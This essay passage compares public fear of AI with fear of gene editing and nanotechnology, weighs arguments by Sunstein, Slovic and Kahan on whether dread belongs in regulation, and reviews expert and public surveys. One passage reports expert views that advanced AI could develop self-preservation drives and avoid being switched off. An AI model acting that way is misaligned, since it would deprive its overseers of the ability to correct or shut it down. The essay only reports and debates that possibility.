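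Familiarity and demand for public debate shared 33 percent of their variance, so most of the variation in demand for debate had other sources. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 technologies, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .17 to .81. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach, so their ratings don't represent the German public. Wanting public debate also doesn't necessarily mean wanting regulation, since someone might want a debate because they think the present rules are too strict.

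### How the three technologies differ

Developers have warned about AI more publicly than is usual for a new product. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2019 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, similarly joined a call for a moratorium on making babies with edited genes.

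Broader laws also cover AI. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and bans some uses, though some of its other requirements do not apply yet. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks.

The table sets these facts beside those from the histories of nanotechnology and gene editing.

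| | AI | Gene editing | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | High, since many people use it themselves | Low for embryos: 44% of Americans had heard nothing about it in 2021 | Low: 37% of Americans had heard nothing about it in 2009 |
| Dread attributes | Loss of control would be involuntary and catastrophic; today's products score near the middle on dread | Changes to embryos are permanent and inherited, but harm would spread slowly | Grey goo would be catastrophic, but few people feared it |
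| Visible benefit | People can try the products | Cures for a small number of patients | Mostly hidden inside ordinary goods |
| Moral objection | Seldom measured | Strong, especially to enhancement and embryo research | Some doubts about whether anyone needed the products |
| Warnings from developers | Company heads warned of extinction | CRISPR pioneers called for a moratorium on edited babies | Scientists raised most of the risks in the press |
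| Precipitating event | Launch of ChatGPT in 2022 | Birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 | None |
| Law that followed | EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, among others | China made implanting edited embryos a crime | Few specific rules, such as Berkeley's reporting requirement |

AI differs from nanotechnology in nearly every row of the table, so any of these differences could explain why AI worries people more. Three technologies are too few to tell the seven explanations apart. But the surveys also show differences between uses, years and people, which can be evidence against an explanation even when they can't prove one.

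### Which explanations hold up?

Familiarity with a technology has no consistent effect on whether people approve of it, though it seems to make them more likely to have an opinion. In Pew's 2021 survey, Americans who had heard a lot about driverless cars were more likely to call them a good idea than those who had heard nothing. For facial recognition by police, those who had heard a lot were more likely to call it a bad idea. Among people more familiar with gene editing for babies, 43 percent thought it a good idea and 31 percent a bad one, compared with 23 and 28 percent of those who had never heard of it. The main difference was in the share who were unsure, which was 26 percent in the more familiar group and 49 percent in the other.

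Familiarity may matter in a different way, by making controversy possible, since people can't worry much about a technology they never think about. Shoppers mostly bought products containing nanotechnology without noticing it, and labels made them see more risk, whereas people can usually tell when a product uses AI. That awareness may explain part of AI's disadvantage, though nobody has tested this for AI and nanotechnology together.

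Visible benefits haven't been enough to make people more optimistic about AI. AI became far more useful to ordinary people between 2021 and 2024, yet the share of Europeans who expected good from it fell. Benefits do help explain why people like some uses of AI, such as for household chores. But the same products made both AI's benefits and its harms more visible, so the overall trend can't show how much the benefits alone affected opinion.

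The dread attributes of a technology change slowly, so they are a poor explanation for fast changes in opinion. Reactors can still cause a catastrophe, but public opinion of nuclear energy improved by ten points in the EU in three years. The gain was about 20 points in both France and Germany, where the survey method had not changed. The most likely reason is the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made nuclear power seem more useful. People may dread nuclear accidents as much as before but now think the benefits are worth the risk.

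Lack of control, one attribute of dread, does have some direct support. About six in ten Americans told Pew that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 57 percent said driverless cars would be more acceptable with a licensed driver on board. In 2025 most Americans also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. But even more people (70 percent) said driverless cars would be more acceptable if they were labeled, which doesn't let anyone steer the car but may help other drivers keep their distance.

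Moral objections can't be the main reason for AI's low rating in Europe. Such objections are well documented for genetic engineering, yet Europeans were more positive about biotechnology than about AI. People can also object to a technology on moral grounds without rejecting it. In Pew's survey, 52 percent said that editing babies' genes to prevent disease was meddling with nature and crossed a line, but only 30 percent called it a bad idea for society. At least two-fifths of those who objected therefore didn't call it a bad idea. For brain chips the figures were closer, at 63 and 56 percent.

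ChatGPT's arrival and developers' warnings are the hardest explanations to separate, because both came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about extinction make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, so the warnings could have contributed to the rise. But the experiments can't show how much of it was due to warnings and how much to people trying the products, reading about cheating students or fearing for their jobs.

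In 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings, twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited, so neither can explain why people were worried in the first place. One woman in her 60s told Pew that AI was "just not normal" and that it was scary because she had read scientists' predictions that robots would make decisions people couldn't control. Her answer combines an objection to something unnatural, a fear of losing control and a warning from experts, and a single survey rating could not show which mattered most to her.

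A survey experiment could separate some of these reasons. Researchers might describe the same unfamiliar technology to everyone, but tell only some people that its developers had warned about it, and only some that an accident had occurred. They could then repeat the experiment with the names "AI", "gene editing" and "nanotechnology" to see how much the names themselves affect people's judgments.

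Public concern doesn't fully explain the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, although later concern may have made the act easier to pass. The American limits on embryo editing and Berkeley's nanotechnology rule also came before any event that might have alarmed the public.

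## Is dread a good guide to how AI should be regulated?

Dread is a poor measure of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a better guide to what people would find objectionable about one, such as having no say in the risk and no way to stop it. Since the early 2000s, legal scholars and psychologists have argued over which of these facts should matter more to lawmakers, usually in debates about older hazards such as nuclear waste or arsenic in drinking water. The argument is harder to settle for advanced AI because there is no record of past catastrophes that could show the public is wrong.

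### Does fear make people ignore the odds?

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that lawmakers should be wary of public fear. He says a sensible reaction to a danger depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, but strong emotion makes people picture the harm and forget the likelihood. In his view, frightened voters will therefore demand expensive rules against unlikely dangers, and politicians who want their votes will pass them.

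His best evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary loss or an imaginary electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but not dangerous electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Participants were very sensitive to the odds of losing money, but they would pay only $3 more to avoid a near-certain shock than to avoid a 1 percent chance of one.

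Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173 percent among students who read the plain version ($71 to $194) and by 81 percent among those who read the gruesome one ($133 to $241). That difference could be due to chance. The dollar increases were also nearly equal ($123 and $108), and the percentages differ mainly because students who read the gruesome version offered more even for the smaller risk. Neither group offered close to ten times as much to eliminate the larger risk, so people seem to handle tiny probabilities badly even when they are calm.

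In another study he describes, the odds of losing money affected how much people would pay for a risky investment but hardly affected how worried they felt. If worry about AI works the same way, polls on concern give lawmakers a poor guide to how likely voters think a catastrophe is.

Ignoring the odds can lead to too little caution as well as too much. People tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat small risks as zero. In one study, 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025. Hope can also make people ignore the odds, which is why lotteries advertise the winnings. Someone fascinated by the prospect of AI curing diseases could think as little about how likely that is as a frightened person does about how likely extinction is.

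Sunstein would give more power to unelected specialists who compare the costs and benefits of each rule. But he thinks they should still consider fear, because it is unpleasant and changes behaviour, as when people refuse to fly. If information fails to calm people, he thinks a cheap safety measure can be worthwhile even when the danger is tiny. The measure may backfire, though, by suggesting that there was something to fear.

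As critics point out, people who seem to ignore the odds often care about other things, such as whether they agreed to the risk. But that can't explain the shock experiment. A shock is equally painful and unwelcome whether its chance is 1 percent or 99 percent, so such concerns don't justify paying nearly the same to avoid it in both cases.

### What a count of expected deaths leaves out

Expected deaths are the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. Suppose skiing and a chemical plant each cause 100 expected deaths a year. The skiers chose their risk and enjoy the sport, while the plant's neighbours never agreed to theirs and get none of the profits. A regulator who counts only expected deaths would treat the two risks alike.

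Paul Slovic thinks the public is right to treat them differently. He wrote that experts and lay people must each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that officials who are really committed to democracy must not simply dismiss public perceptions as due to "bounded rationality", the limits on people's time, information and reasoning.

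Several features that make people dread a hazard are also reasonable grounds for complaint about advanced AI. People who never use it would share the risk without consenting, and they couldn't steer or switch off a system that a company runs. A single failure might kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from it. The profits would go mostly to the developers and their investors. These complaints don't depend on exaggerating the probability of disaster, though they would carry little weight if it were zero.

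Sunstein accepts that fairness and suffering should count, but he argues that they explain only part of the disagreement between experts and the public. He attributes the rest to ignorance of the facts or neglect of the odds. The nuclear ratings of the 1970s support him to some extent because they show a disagreement about facts. Many lay people expected far more deaths in a disastrous year than government experts considered credible.

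But a person who is wrong about the death toll can still be right about consent. Officials could correct the mistake and then ask whether the person still objects. But they shouldn't give a hazard extra weight based on its whole dread score, because that score includes how many people a disaster would kill, which expected deaths already count.

Slovic's argument also doesn't settle how much weight the other concerns should get. Chauncey Starr once estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, but few regulators would want to give one death from an involuntary risk as much weight as 1,000 deaths from voluntary risks.

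### Emotion as a judgment about values

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments of value to dispute the idea that emotion is a crude substitute for calculation. Grief, for example, is how a person recognises the loss of someone who mattered to them. He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had dulled their emotions and left them less able to recognise what might affect the things they cared about. If emotions reveal what people value, lawmakers who exclude them lose information that cost-benefit tables don't contain.

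On this view, a person who fears an activity is often judging what allowing it would imply about their society. In one survey, 87 percent of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. These people haven't miscalculated anything, and new crime statistics wouldn't change their minds. Opposition to AI judges could be similar. Evidence that AI judges make fewer mistakes won't satisfy someone who believes that only a human should send another human to prison.

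Kahan also points out that in his nanotechnology study, feeling predicted opinion more strongly among people who knew more about the technology. This would be surprising if feeling only filled in for missing knowledge, but he doesn't consider the result conclusive.

In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality. If people's politics determine whether they think a reactor will leak, they are using their values to answer a factual question, and their values don't affect whether it leaks. This is a good reply when the dispute is about facts, but it doesn't work against the gun owners, who had accepted the facts for the sake of argument.

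Another difficulty is that fear can express ugly values. Kahan gives the example of patients who are afraid of catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept much larger surgical risks. Their fear may express contempt for people they associate with AIDS. He answers that lawmakers can judge an emotion to be right or wrong, just as they judge an argument, so they can consider it without acting on it. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), an earlier critique of Sunstein, concedes that cost-benefit analysis may help keep intolerant values out of the law.

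Even a decent value may not tell a regulator what to do. The philosopher Michael Stocker (2008) observes that the values behind emotions are usually available "only in outline". "Humans should stay in charge", for example, could justify anything from requiring a human signature on each court judgment to banning systems smarter than people. Huang, in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, adds that emotions vary so much between people and situations that they may conflict even on whether to regulate.

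Pollsters could find out how much of the opposition to advanced AI is about values by asking people whether they would still object if the technology were safe. Objections based on danger should mostly disappear, leaving those based on principle. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, which suggests that evidence of safety would satisfy many of them. But the pollsters chose that condition, and some respondents might want the pause to continue even after such proof.

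### When nobody knows the odds

Most of Sunstein's examples of public overreaction concern dangers that people can count. During the American panic over shark attacks in the summer of 2001, for instance, anyone could check how rare the attacks were. People can't check the risk of losing control of advanced AI in the same way. Computer scientists' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

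Sunstein makes an exception for such cases. He distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Under uncertainty, he considers it reasonable to follow the maximin principle and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building advanced AI is extinction, and the worst outcome of waiting is a few more decades of today's diseases, maximin favours waiting. So if the probability of an AI catastrophe really is unknowable, his argument against public fear becomes an argument for caution.

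However, his own criticism of the precautionary principle applies here too. Under that principle, governments should block an activity until scientists show it to be harmless, and he objects that blocking it can also cause harm. Someone who thinks a pause would let a reckless rival build the technology first sees extinction as a possible result of either choice, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Maximin also discards whatever evidence about probability exists, and researchers who believe they have such evidence won't agree that the odds are unknown.

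Counting expected deaths made the fear of nuclear power look foolish, but it does not have that effect on the fear of AI. The official estimate was that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had a one-in-two-million chance of happening in any year, which works out to about one expected death every 600 years. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone would mean about eight million expected deaths. That probability is only an illustration, but a regulator who dismisses the danger because expected deaths are low has to be confident that the true probability is far smaller.

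It's also unclear whether the public neglects probability when it judges AI. People fixated on a vivid worst case would probably rate extinction as the greatest risk, but Germans saw more risk in AI that makes hiring and firing decisions.

### Are AI experts calmer than the public?

Lawmakers who don't trust public fear as a guide need better-informed people to consult. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares how 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts rated the same 71 statements about AI over the next ten years. The averages below are on scales from −100 to 100.

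| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit, but still rated these futures as slightly bad on average. The differences are small compared with the variation within each group. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and by emailing about 450 people. Fewer than half of those who took part called themselves experts or recognised authorities.

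The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. When the researchers used both to predict overall value, risk had about a third of the weight of benefit among experts (−0.195 against 0.623) and about half among the public (−0.361 against 0.703). How much a given harm should count against a given benefit is a question of values, and technical expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to answer it for other people. The difference therefore doesn't show that the public overreacts to risk.

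The survey also asked about risk "for yourself personally", and an AI researcher may be right to feel safer than a translator or a driver. Experts gave AI that threatens their professional future a risk rating of −13.3, while the public gave it 15.1. A regulator who adopted the experts' ratings might overlook the people most exposed to harm, which is the kind of unfairness Slovic worries about. Personal circumstances may not explain the whole difference, though, since people in both groups answered a separate question about risk to society much as they had answered the one about themselves.

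Nor were the experts less worried about everything.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60.2 | 68.9 | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| escapes human control | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| divides society | 43.8 | 42.4 | 58.3 | 46.7 |
| can recreate itself | 12.0 | 21.2 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
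| knows everything about me | 34.6 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 60.8 |

The experts were far less worried than the public about driverless cars, but saw more risk in AI that invades privacy, divides society or reproduces itself. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The experts thought extinction within ten years was very unlikely, and the public's much higher rating could be because vivid images distorted their judgment. Both groups answered by 2025, and expert opinion may have changed as AI has advanced.

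Other surveys show more alarm among experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve serious research and still attract exaggerated claims. The paper also cites a much larger survey in which roughly 40 percent of AI researchers saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

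Field found that some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if it misbehaves, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Ignorance might explain the lack of concern, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about safety. Only a tenth of those Field emailed took part, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

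A government that hands AI policy to experts would still have to decide which experts to trust. Choosing mainly industry engineers would produce a different policy from choosing mainly safety researchers. When asked to rate their agreement on a five-point scale with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, engineers and researchers from industry averaged 3.57, while safety researchers averaged 1.57.

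### Do worried people vote on AI?

Elected politicians respond more to how many people would change their vote over a rule than to how many support it. For example, 60 percent of voters might want strict AI rules and 10 percent might oppose them. If 2 percent of the supporters and 20 percent of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a politician who backs the rules gains 1.2 percent of the electorate but loses 2 percent, a net loss even though most voters want the rules.

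Most polls about AI can't show whether anything like this is happening, because they cover only AI. Respondents don't have to say whether it matters more to them than prices or health care, so even very broad support for safety rules doesn't establish that AI is a high priority for voters. People's actions are more informative. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, for example, far more people wanted politicians to intervene over AI than signed a petition about it.

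The US midterm elections of November 2026 fit this pattern. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. These are everyday harms rather than the loss of control that would rate highest on dread. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

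Transformer also reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the AI industry did poorly. Voters may have rewarded candidates who promised safeguards, but Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well whatever voters thought of AI.

Politicians may pass AI safeguards even if the issue didn't win them their seats, as long as they believe that voters want safeguards and that few would punish them for passing some. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though President Trump would still have to sign it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.
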